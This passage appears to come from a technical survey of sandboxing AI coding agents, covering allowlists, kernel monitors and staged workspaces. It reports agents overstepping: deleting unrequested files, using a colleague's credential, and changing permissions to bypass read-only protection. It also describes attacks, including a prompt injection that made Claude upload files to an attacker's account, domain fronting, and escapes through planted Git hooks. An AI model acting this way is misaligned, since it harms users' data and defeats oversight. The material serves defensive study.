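Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It relies on the host name the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could bypass the filter through domain fronting, where a program connects to an approved site but names a different one inside the encrypted request. This works only if both sites use the same hosting service and the service accepts the mismatch. Users who need a stronger guarantee can supply their own proxy that decrypts traffic and install its certificate in the sandbox.

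A decrypting proxy handles every password and private document that passes through it in unencrypted form, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in a proxy that only forwards encrypted data. The risk is small for Ana's package downloads because the libraries are public. She might choose not to decrypt connections to the shop's payment provider.

Allowing only `GET` requests does not stop all data from leaving either, because a program can put text in the path of a request and the package server will receive it. But the rule does prevent the program from publishing a package that contains Ana's keys, which would be worse because anyone could download them.

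### Data leaving through an approved domain

A network rule can identify the destination correctly and still let data reach an attacker. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's own application programming interface (API), the service through which programs use Claude, so the API's domain was on the allowlist. The attack went through that domain:

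1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key, a credential that belonged to the attacker's Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It sent them to the API's file-upload service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found Anthropic's domain on the allowlist and let the request through.
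5. The API stored the files in the attacker's account.

Pinning addresses would not have helped, because the request did go to Anthropic. A ban on uploads might have stopped it, but would also have blocked legitimate ones. The problem was the key, which determined whose account received the files.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to decrypt requests to the API. When a session starts, the machine receives its own token, a credential with limited rights that Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's. The proxy forwards only requests that carry this token, so it rejects any that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

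The proxy in the virtual machine can compare a request with the session's token. The API servers couldn't easily make this check, because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program by the time it reaches them. Hidden instructions might still lead Claude to upload a file, but the file would go to an account the attacker can't open.

Running the proxy inside the virtual machine also has a drawback, because a program that gained administrator rights there might be able to interfere with the proxy, much as it could disable a security monitor.

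### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but after the Cowork case it recommended treating each entry as a grant of capability, because a program may be able to use every function it can reach at an approved domain. An entry for a website is therefore much less precise than one of Capsicum's file handles. A read-only handle lets a program do nothing but read one file, whereas a website may offer hundreds of functions to anyone with an account.

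| Entry on Ana's list | Why she adds it | What else it may permit | A narrower grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public package server | To download libraries | Publishing a package | `GET` requests only |
| Code-hosting site | To fetch the shop's code | Writing to somebody else's repository | Her repository and her credential only |
| Model provider's API | To run the agent | Uploading files to another account | Requests with the session's token only |
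| Service that fetches web pages | To read documentation | Contacting a site that isn't on the list | The documentation site itself |

The program can misuse these functions without Ana's credentials, because an attacker can supply a key along with the instructions, as in the Cowork case. Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains such as GitHub's, since data can be sent out through them.

For each entry in the allowlist, Ana can ask whether a stranger could retrieve something her agent wrote there. The answer is probably no for a package server that only her company uses, and yes for a public code-hosting site. Each is a single entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much access they give.

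Approving a destination also exposes any flaws in its software to the agent, even if that software is meant to restrict access. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, which was their only permitted network access.

A proxy therefore needs prompt security updates and as little network access of its own as possible. It also helps to remove the package server from the list of approved destinations once Ana's installer has finished.

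## Can the kernel enforce rules that depend on what the agent has already done?

Ana's tests read `.env`, the shop's file of passwords, to check that the shop loads its settings, and the package installer needs the network. If a fixed allowlist permits both, a test script can read the passwords and send them away, but if it forbids either, the test run fails. Ana could put the tests and the installer in separate sandboxes, but only if she knew in advance what each program would need. She wants a rule about order that lets a program read `.env` or use the network, but stops it from sending anything after it has read the file.

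The first example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is almost the same rule. His monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it permanently into the second state, and it permits sending only in the first.

Schneider also showed that such a monitor, which follows one run of a program and can stop it, can enforce only rules that a run breaks at some definite step. "No sending after reading" is such a rule. The monitor can't enforce "Nothing in `.env` may influence what leaves the machine", because that depends on what the program would have sent if the passwords had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. To keep a secret from leaving, it must therefore enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless messages. Under Ana's rule, for example, a test runner that reads `.env` and then asks a server for the time gets an error.

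### Adding checks with a memory

Landlock's rules don't change with what a program has read. To get rules that do, an administrator can add checks to the kernel as eBPF programs, small pieces of code that the kernel runs when a particular event occurs. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only if its verifier can establish that the program will finish and will use only valid memory. An eBPF program therefore can't, for example, search a directory tree of unlimited depth.

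Whether an eBPF program can refuse an action depends on where in the kernel it runs. At the LSM checkpoint for creating a socket, for example, the kernel creates the socket if the program returns 0 and refuses if it returns an error (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*). A program attached to a Linux tracepoint runs after the event, when it's too late to refuse. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a rule language whose compiler rejects any rule that would require the kernel to refuse an event it can only observe.

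eBPF programs can keep data from one event to the next in tables called maps. Process and inode numbers make poor keys for a map because Linux reuses them. Linux also offers storage that belongs to the kernel's own record of a process or an inode and disappears with it, which *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses to track which agent process touched which file.

These checks can affect every process on the machine, so Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) describes them as a tool for privileged users. According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, Linux 5.8 introduced a separate capability, CAP_BPF, for privileged eBPF operations. Before that, these operations required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is so broad that the manual says it could be called "the new root". Ana's harness can set up Landlock with her ordinary permissions, but she needs a privileged service for eBPF. The agent's commands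 must not have that service's privileges, or they could interfere with the checks.

The service's startup steps also have to run in the right order. Galletta's service loads the eBPF programs, fills in the list of processes to monitor, and only then connects the programs to their checkpoints. If it connected them first, a rule that kills processes would briefly apply to every process on the machine.

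### Allow, deny or no egress

ContractWarden, which Cui and colleagues presented in September 2026, enforces rules like Ana's. She declares the files and directories that matter, and each task gets a contract that gives every declared file or directory one of three settings.

| Setting | What programs in the task can do | Where Ana might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Whatever the machine's other rules permit | `/home/ana/shop/src` |
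| `deny` | Nothing: the kernel refuses to open, create, truncate, rename or delete | `/home/ana/private` |
| `no_egress` | Use the file locally, but not the network afterwards | `/home/ana/shop/.env` |

A model may propose the settings, but Ana confirms each one. The privileged service rejects a contract that omits a declared item, lists one twice or names an unknown one.

If the service attached the rules after the command had started, the command could act before they took effect. ContractWarden prevents this with a gate:

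1. A launcher creates a child process, which waits and has not yet loaded the command.
2. The launcher obtains a pidfd for the child and sends it to the service with the contract.
3. The service checks who sent the request and whether the pidfd matches the process number.
4. The service installs the rules, attaches the task's state to the child and reads it back.
5. The launcher opens the gate, and the child loads `./run-tests`.

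If any of this fails, the child stays behind the gate and the service undoes whatever it had installed.

The service turns each declared path into a device and inode number, so the `deny` on `private` also covers `config/settings.toml`, the hard link that Landlock let through. Her tests would then need their own settings file. For a declared directory, the service lists the files already in it, and the kernel checks the parent directories of files that appear later.

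The `no_egress` setting needs a record that travels with the data. Every process, and every file, pipe or socket that ContractWarden supports, has a state ⟨L, E⟩. E is a single bit, and a process with E = 1 can't use the network. L is a row of 64 bits, one for each active task, which records the tasks whose contracts apply. When information may pass from *x* to *y*, the kernel joins the two states:

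S(y) ← ⟨L(x) OR L(y), E(x) OR E(y)⟩

A join sets a bit to 1 if it is 1 on either side, and no later join can set it back to 0. The kernel makes this join from parent to child when a process starts another, from process to file when a process gets write access, and from file to process when it gets read access. L matters for `deny` rules. For example, if a program in another task reads a file that Ana's test run wrote, it picks up the test run's bit and can no longer open the files denied to that run.

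### Connecting first, reading later

Suppose the test runner belongs to one task and an uploader, which publishes test reports, belongs to another. They share only the workspace. The last three columns give the value of E after each step.

| Step | Result | Test runner | `report.txt` | Uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test runner connects to `packages.example` and sends a request | Allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
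| It reads `.env` | Allowed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It sends again over the same connection | Refused | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It writes the passwords to `report.txt` | Allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The uploader connects to its server | Allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The uploader reads `report.txt` | Allowed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The uploader sends the report | Refused | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel sets the test runner's bit as part of the decision to let it open `.env`, so the test runner never has the file without the bit. A check only at `connect` would miss a later send over an existing connection. ContractWarden checks when a process creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends, including sends made with the ordinary `write` call.

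The label would also have reached the uploader through a pipe or a Unix socket. The two ends of a Unix socket have different inodes, so the kernel stores the sender's state in a separate record, and the receiver inherits that state when it reads from the socket.

The package installer can still download libraries because the test script started it separately and it never read `.env`. A parent process doesn't acquire the label when a child that has read the file exits, but it does if it reads the child's output through a pipe.

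That last case is awkward for an agent, because the harness reads the test output and sends it over the network to the model's provider. The agent loses contact with its model if the label reaches the harness, but exempting the harness means that any password the tests print goes to the provider. Cui and colleagues did not test a realistic agent session, so their results don't show how much trouble this would cause.

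*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a label to the agent's context, the text that the model works from. The system runs each command on a temporary layer over the filesystem, traces its system calls and holds its network requests in a proxy. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit every action. If a command prints `.env`, the context takes on the file's label, and the rules can then restrict what later commands send. The model's provider still receives the file's passwords, but it is harder for an injected instruction to get them to anyone else. Tether makes these decisions outside the kernel, using the trace.

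### What the 570 runs tested

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties, 30 times each in random order, and all 570 runs passed. They judged each run by what the system calls returned and what happened to the files and connections, which is better evidence than the monitor's own log.

| Area | Examples of what the tests confirmed |
|---|---|
| Separation | A sibling process keeps its network access, and a new process with a reused number starts with a clean state |
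| Spread of labels | The restriction follows data through child processes, files, pipes and Unix sockets |
| Refusal | Four ways of sending over an open connection all fail, and a refused file operation leaves no trace |
| Start-up and changes | Six kinds of faulty set-up never start the command, and removing a rule doesn't clear a label already acquired |

The researchers derived the 19 properties from their own design, so the tests show that the prototype does what they built it to do. Repeating each test helps to catch unstable behaviour but can't reveal a way around the rules that nobody thought of. One of the 19 confirms a limit of the prototype, which covers a file 31 directories below a protected directory but not a file at depth 32.

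Sistla and colleagues gave Tether a harder test by telling a model to get past it, either by sending out a secret file or by changing a protected one. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers repaired gaps such as hard links that the tracing had missed. The designers' own checks would probably have missed some of those gaps, and ContractWarden's evaluation did not include an active opponent.

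### Forgotten files and spreading labels

ContractWarden protects only what Ana declares. If she forgets the file that holds her cloud credentials, a program can read it and send it out, and the contract will still count as complete. Landlock, by contrast, denies access to any directory that nobody listed. Cui and colleagues suggest combining them, with Landlock or a container as the outer limit and ContractWarden for the few files inside it that need a rule about later behaviour.

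Declaring a whole directory is also safer than declaring a single file, because an editor may give `.env` a new inode number when saving it.

The remaining limits come partly from what the verifier accepts. The kernel climbs only a limited number of parent directories, and the service rejects a contract that expands into more than 4,096 entries. Only 64 tasks can be active at once. When a task ends, the service can't safely reuse its bit for a new one, because a file may still carry the old mark. The prototype has no list of approved destinations, so a program that has read `.env` can't contact even a server that Ana trusts with the passwords.

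Labels that spread too far will probably be the biggest daily nuisance. The kernel doesn't track individual bytes, so if the test runner reads `.env` and then opens a shared log for writing, the log gets the label even if no password is written to it. Every program that later reads the log gets the label too. Over a long session, more and more of the workspace could be cut off from the network. Removing a label safely requires declassification, in which someone with the authority to do so decides that the data may now leave. ContractWarden doesn't offer this within a task. If ordinary programs could declassify data, the test script could clear the passwords to leave.

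Tether has the same difficulty. It wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, 17 of them because a program had read a secret or sensitive file, typically through a command such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a directory. The search opens the secret files along with the rest, and a trace of system calls doesn't show whether the program used their contents. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls. Schneider's argument also implies that a monitor that can't measure influence has to treat all possible influence as actual influence.

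### Project instructions as kernel rules

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues presented in June 2026, covers a broader range of rules. They studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found that 64% of the 2,116 statements were rules of conduct. About 29% of these rules concerned a single event. Another 16% depended on several events, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. Typical examples require the agent to update the documentation when behaviour changes or to work through a checklist before a release.

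The sample favours recent projects about AI agents, so other software may have a different mix. A language model sorted the statements, and human reviewers checked 100 of them.

An ActPlane rule names a source of information, an operation, an effect, and usually a reason for the agent to read. Ana's rule might look like this:

```
source SECRET = file "/home/ana/shop/.env"

rule keep-passwords-local:
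  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has read .env. Download in a separate process."
```

The first line creates the label SECRET. A process acquires it by reading `.env`, and the kernel then blocks the process from opening any new connections. Besides `block`, a rule can use `notify`, which only informs the agent, or `kill`, which ends the process after the operation. `block` is the right choice for a secret because killing the process after it has acted may be too late. A rule can also require events to happen in a certain order, as the Go project's rule about tests does.

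ActPlane's labels spread from a process to its children and through reads, writes and connections, much as in ContractWarden. But ActPlane has many labels, while ContractWarden has one network bit, so Ana could let a program that has read customer records connect to the shop's payment provider and refuse the same connection to a program that has read `.env`.

ActPlane organises rules into policy domains, one for each tree of processes. A child domain inherits every rule of its parent and may add its own, but can't remove or weaken what it inherited:

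policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local rules of D

The agent can add rules while it works, and a checker in the kernel examines each new rule. If an inherited rule forbids commits unless the tests have run, the checker rejects any new rule that would create a label to satisfy that exception. Rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts therefore hold even if an attacker takes over the agent completely. The agent's own rules offer less assurance because a hijacked agent can simply not write any.

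Only a rule's author may clear its labels, and only within the author's own domain and those below it. When labels have spread too far, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new subprocess that doesn't inherit them. Whoever starts it must be trustworthy, because a test script that could remove its own label this way could then send the passwords.

### Preventing unsafe actions in 361 tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks whose instructions call for an action with an unsafe side effect, such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. For each task, a model wrote rules from the task description, and ActPlane loaded them before the agent started. The model had no access to the scoring or to earlier runs. It found something to restrict in 303 tasks and nothing concrete in the other 58.

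Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With it, the kernel stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these, or 74%. Some of the remaining 28 involved harm in a chat message or a file's contents, neither of which ActPlane inspects. In others, the model had written a suitable rule, but the agent caused the effect inside a separate service, for example by changing a database, and no checkpoint covered that route.

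The rules also intervened in roughly 40 (16%) of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without them. Ana might accept that rate for an agent that handles payroll, but she would probably switch the system off if it interrupted ordinary coding jobs that often.

The 74% applies to tasks in which the request itself describes the dangerous act, so a model can work out from it what to forbid. If Ana asks why her tests fail and the dangerous instruction is in a library's comment, the model can't infer the danger from her request. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about protection against injected instructions. For that, Ana would need standing rules about her secrets.

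### Why the overheads differ so much

Zheng and colleagues report overheads of 1.9% to 8.4% for ActPlane, and Cui and colleagues report 12% to 62% for ContractWarden. But when Cui and colleagues ran both systems on the same work, ActPlane was slower.

| System | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, measured by its developers | Replay of an agent session, 32 rules | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, measured by its developers | Compiling the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% |
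| ActPlane, measured by its developers | Compiling the Linux kernel, 100 rules | Up to 8.4% |
| ContractWarden | Opening and reading files, virtual machine | 12.0–12.9% |
| ActPlane, measured by Cui and colleagues | The same, virtual machine | 33.4–61.0% |
| ContractWarden | Opening and reading files, physical machine | 35.8–61.5% |
| ActPlane, measured by Cui and colleagues | The same, physical machine | 136.9–179.0% |

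The percentages depend mainly on what else the computer was doing. A compiler spends most of its time calculating, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so a small delay at each file access barely affects the total time. ContractWarden's benchmark does almost nothing except open, read and close files. In a separate measurement on Linux 7.0, the full system added about 255 milliseconds to a million open-read-close rounds, or about a quarter of a microsecond each. This was a 33% increase because an unmonitored round takes less than a microsecond.

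Galletta found that BPFence added 18% to a bare open-and-close and reduced the throughput of a busy web server by 5.5%.

The same effect explains why ContractWarden's overhead looks worse on the physical machine. Reading the public files took 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine, and ContractWarden added 1.8 seconds. On the physical machine, reading them took 0.8 seconds and ContractWarden added 0.5, which is a shorter delay but a much larger share of the reading time.

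ActPlane's overhead also grows with the number of rules. Opening a file takes 0.58 microseconds without it, 1.24 with one rule and 13.4 with a hundred. ActPlane looks up the file's path and goes through the rules, whereas ContractWarden compares inode numbers. This difference may explain part of the gap in overhead between them. In Galletta's measurements, working out the path took about 70% of the time of a simple check.

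The direct comparison deserves some caution. ContractWarden's developers ran it themselves on one computer and one virtual machine, using a fixed version of ActPlane that needed Linux 6.15. They tested only file access, not networking, starting processes or a real agent session.

They also ran that version of ActPlane through their 19 security properties, once each. It passed nine, failed three and met four in part, while the other three were unsupported or worked differently. A main reason for the shortfall was that ActPlane had no check at the moment of sending. Under Ana's ActPlane rule, a process that connected before it read `.env` could therefore still send, which is a real gap for her purpose. But the properties came from ContractWarden's design, and none of them tested rules such as "run the tests before committing", which ContractWarden can't express.

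ContractWarden slows file access even for programs that have nothing to do with the agent. When it was loaded but the measured program was not registered, file access took 8% to 14% longer, because the kernel runs the check for every process before it can establish that no contract applies. File access in Ana's editor and browser would be slower too, though she would be unlikely to notice during ordinary work.

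### Who should write the rules?

Zheng and colleagues want the agent to write most of the rules, because most need context from the project, which the agent has usually just read. Writing rules this way is also cheap. A model turned all 607 enforceable rules from the study into ActPlane's language in 34 minutes, at about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. Only two needed a second attempt to compile.

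A rule that compiles can still be wrong. In the 190-trace comparison, badly worded rules caused most of the false alarms. But the agent can repair its rules as it works. On 21 coding tasks that the researchers picked because they contained enforceable instructions, a model revised the rules 110 times, and the score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points.

Cui and colleagues give the final decision to a person because a model that proposes a contract may have read an attacker's text or may misjudge a file. The proposal has no effect until Ana confirms it. With three settings per file, confirming a contract is a much smaller task than writing a program. The researchers don't assume that she will choose correctly, and they haven't tested whether people can make these choices well or quickly. If every task brought a new contract, approval fatigue would probably set in, as it did with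 Claude Code's permission prompts.

The two positions partly overlap. ActPlane also reserves rules such as "never expose API keys" for a higher authority, which may be the user, and ContractWarden also lets a model write the first draft. They differ over whether a model may make the final decision on a safety rule. Zheng and colleagues allow it if the model finishes before the agent starts, as in the 361-task test, whereas Cui and colleagues never allow it.

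Ana can reasonably decide who writes each rule by how much harm a mistake would do. The files that must never leave her laptop are few and seldom change, so she can list them once and keep the list where the agent can't access it. The agent can write the rules about tests and documentation, since a mistake there would only block a commit.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, gives the kernel a smaller role. It treats eBPF as a backstop, on the grounds that system calls don't show what the user intended or whether a combination of actions breaks a rule. This underestimates what the kernel can do about combinations, since ContractWarden blocks one of them, reading and then sending, in the kernel. The specification is right about intention, because only the harness keeps Ana's conversation with the model.

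Sistla and colleagues offer a way to check model-written rules. A model drafted Tether's policy and revised it until it gave good results on recorded sessions. The finished policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, so the researchers also stated seven short guarantees that Ana could review more easily. One is that secret data never reaches an outside server. They produced a computer-checked proof that the policy upholds all seven over any sequence of actions, however long.

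The proof assumes that Tether accurately describes what each command did. If the tracing misses a copy, as it did with hard links in an early version, the file can leave the machine even though the policy's guarantees formally hold. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but that scope excluded background processes and databases, and the researchers had refined the policy on sessions from the same benchmarks.

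## What harm remains when every access rule is enforced correctly?

Suppose Ana's sandbox works exactly as she configured it. The agent's commands can write only in `/home/ana/shop`, can't open anything in `/home/ana/private` and can connect only to `packages.example`. They can still delete the shop's source code, because her rules let them delete files in the workspace. The agent can also tidy up a file that nobody asked it to touch, or write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs with all of Ana's permissions. Ana may also have made a mistake in the rules, which the sandbox would then enforce as written.

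### Damage inside the workspace

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files across 13 harnesses. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. The harm reached beyond the project directory in 42% of these cases, so a rule about the workspace boundary would not have helped in most of them. Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the reports described the outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People tend to post about harmful accidents, so these figures describe the kinds of harm that occur but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

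Ana's Git history protects less than she might expect. It leaves out work since her last commit and any files she has told Git to ignore, which often include `.env`. Git also keeps the history in the project's `.git` directory, which the agent may be able to delete. Claude Cowork's option to forbid deletion in a folder helps a little, but a program allowed to write to a file can presumably still empty it.

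A copy-on-write workspace keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until somebody accepts them. In Sandlock, the supervisor redirects each write to a separate directory. When a program reads a file, it gets the changed copy if there is one and the original otherwise. After the command ends, Sandlock can commit the changes to the real workspace, discard them or keep them for inspection. According to Docs.rs, it normally commits them if the command succeeds. A dry run lists the changes and then discards them. Ana should use the dry run for a script she doesn't trust, because a script can delete the wrong files and still finish successfully.

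Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the existing one and stages every change the agent makes. Suppose the agent runs a clean-up script:

| What the script does | What the agent's programs find afterwards | What is on Ana's real disk before she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites `src/cart.js` | The new text | The old text |
| Deletes `README.md` | No such file | The file |
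| Renames `images` to `assets` | Only `assets` | Only `images` |
| Uploads a package to `packages.example` | The server's confirmation | No change, but the server has the package |

When a program opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and sends the writes there. It maps each changed path to a staged copy, to an original file under another name, or to nothing if the agent deleted it. It records every change in a journal. At the end, Ana gets a list of the net changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

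YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach, so some mistakes never reach Ana.

The YoloFS evaluation used 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three because they seemed to fit the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original directory, which the agent took for normal behaviour.

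The changes in those three projects were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But a program acted as the user in these tests, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the results don't show whether Ana would spot one bad deletion among several hundred changes. Approval fatigue could affect her review, as it affects how people respond to permission prompts.

YoloFS slows work only slightly. In a test based on Linux kernel development, it matched the ordinary filesystem's speed, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

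Neither system can take back what a program has already sent. If Ana discards the changes in the table, the package stays on the server, and anybody who has downloaded it keeps their copy. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests in Sandlock's proxy until the user commits the command's changes. This could work for a notification that needs no reply, but the package installer can't continue until it receives the library it requested.

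Reading a secret is just as hard to undo once the text has reached the model's provider. YoloFS therefore checks reads before they happen. A rule on a path can allow access, refuse it or ask Ana, and the most specific rule applies. She can allow access to the whole workspace except `.env`, which she can't do with Landlock. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

### Actions nobody asked for

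Even a complete list of changes doesn't show Ana which ones her request justified. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, a user casually asked Claude Code to clean up a directory, and it deleted all five files there: two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials.

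Ana's access rules would have allowed all of these deletions. A program deletes `scratch.tmp` and `.env.old` with the same system call, in the same directory and with the same permissions. Only Ana's intention distinguishes them, and the kernel has no record of it. She could write a rule to protect `.env.old`, but only if she remembered that the file existed and mattered. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in his survey addressed unrequested actions.

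The 17.1% figure that Rashidi cites comes from one part of this study. Qu and colleagues wrote the request for each of 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the agent was authorised to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Unrequested actions with the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
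| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers picked these scenarios by hand and describe the results as an upper bound. When they also varied other features, such as the wording of the request and the complexity of the files, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Their main benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. The choice of product made a large difference, even with the same model:

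| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks the user before it continues, while the others ran with few or no interruptions. Its caution didn't obviously make it less useful, since it completed slightly more tasks than they did, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The rates of unrequested actions may be somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found that the automatic scoring had missed no unrequested actions, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all in one category of scenario.

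Qu and colleagues treat a statement of what the agent is allowed to do as a problem for test designers, because the agent can follow it without working out what the user wants. For Ana, writing one is an easy precaution, since "Delete only `scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`" leaves the agent much less to guess than "clean this up".

Newer models still overstep, though usually not by much. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations. A model continued 100 real coding sessions by playing the user and inventing the results of commands. The tested models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most concerning. But the share of sessions with the behaviour under test ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mainly on the situation. When the agent's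 own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100.

In another situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Some agents got around the protection, for example by changing its permissions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 did not. If Ana marks her own file as read-only, any process with her identity can normally undo that. A read-only mount would stop all three models, but she would have to know in advance which files to protect.

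### Files that a trusted program runs later

Programs outside the sandbox also read the workspace. Git runs hooks, editors run tasks, and the agent harness reads its settings there. Suppose an injected instruction leads the agent to write a Git hook:

1. A sandboxed command creates the hook in the project. Ana's rules allow the write because the file is in the workspace.
2. The session ends, and the sandbox has blocked every forbidden access.
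3. Ana commits some work of her own. Git runs the hook with her permissions, so it can read her keys and use the network.

No rule was broken, because none applied to Ana's own copy of Git. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every escape they found across Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, it was enough for the agent to leave behind content that trusted software on the host then executed, loaded or assumed to be harmless.

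NVIDIA recommends nine controls for coding agents and considers three of them mandatory.

| Control | Status | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Sending data out, or giving an attacker remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Changing files that run automatically, such as a shell's start-up file |
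| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Adding commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Searching the computer for secrets |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Running hooks and helper programs without restrictions |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Taking over the host through a kernel flaw |
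| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Reusing an old approval for a harmful action |
| Supply only the credentials that the task needs | Recommended | Stealing the user's other credentials |
| Recreate the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Collecting secrets and code left over from earlier work |

The rule on configuration files is unusually strict. NVIDIA wants no approval prompt to override it, so that only the user can change these files, by editing them directly. That avoids relying on a tired user to recognise a dangerous setting. But the advice to ask for approval every time could bring back approval fatigue. NVIDIA tries to limit prompts by allowing ordinary work in the workspace without asking and refusing all access to the most sensitive files.

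A list of protected files is never quite complete. When Anthropic's sandbox runtime starts on Linux, it reliably protects configuration files at the top of the project but searches only shallowly for copies in subdirectories, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*.

A file can be dangerous even if it contains only text. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can persist in an agent's memory or in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Blocking the agent from writing to `CLAUDE.md` keeps injected instructions out of that file, but also stops the agent from updating the project's instructions.

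Protecting configuration files also leaves ordinary code unprotected. The agent's job is to edit files such as `build.sh`, and if Ana runs the edited script in her own terminal, the script has all of her permissions. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* advises against letting an agent write to any path from which something is later executed. A coding agent can't follow this strictly, because somebody will eventually run the code it writes.

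Ana can instead run that code inside the sandbox until she has reviewed it. She can do the same with helper programs. Anthropic notes that Claude Code runs some programs outside the shell sandbox, including language servers, which analyse code while the user works on it. If the harness, the editor and their helpers are all behind one boundary, a planted setting gives an attacker little access beyond what the agent's own commands already had.

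A staged workspace helps too. Ana's copy of Git reads the real disk, so it can't run a hook that exists only among the agent's staged changes. The new hook also appears in the list she reviews, although she still has to recognise it as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking which files came from the user, the repository and the agent, which could help a review tool flag such a file.

The dangerous settings may also come with the project, before the agent has written anything, as in the flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had consented. A developer could be affected just by downloading a repository to review a proposed change and starting Claude Code there. Rashidi describes a separately catalogued flaw that allowed a malicious repository to steal data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the repository.

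Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

The user's consent also has limits. If Ana trusts a project and an update later changes its settings, her approval doesn't cover the new settings. A harness could store a hash of the settings she approved and ask again if the settings no longer match it, much as Commey's broker ties an approval to a commit's contents. She may also trust a malicious project from the start, like the employee who pasted a malicious prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

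### When the policy is wrong

So far, Ana's rules have at least matched her intentions. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey relies on an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in the policy. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit in Sandlock. It can run one stage of a task with private data and no network, and another with the network and no private data, but it can't check whether dividing the task this way is sensible.

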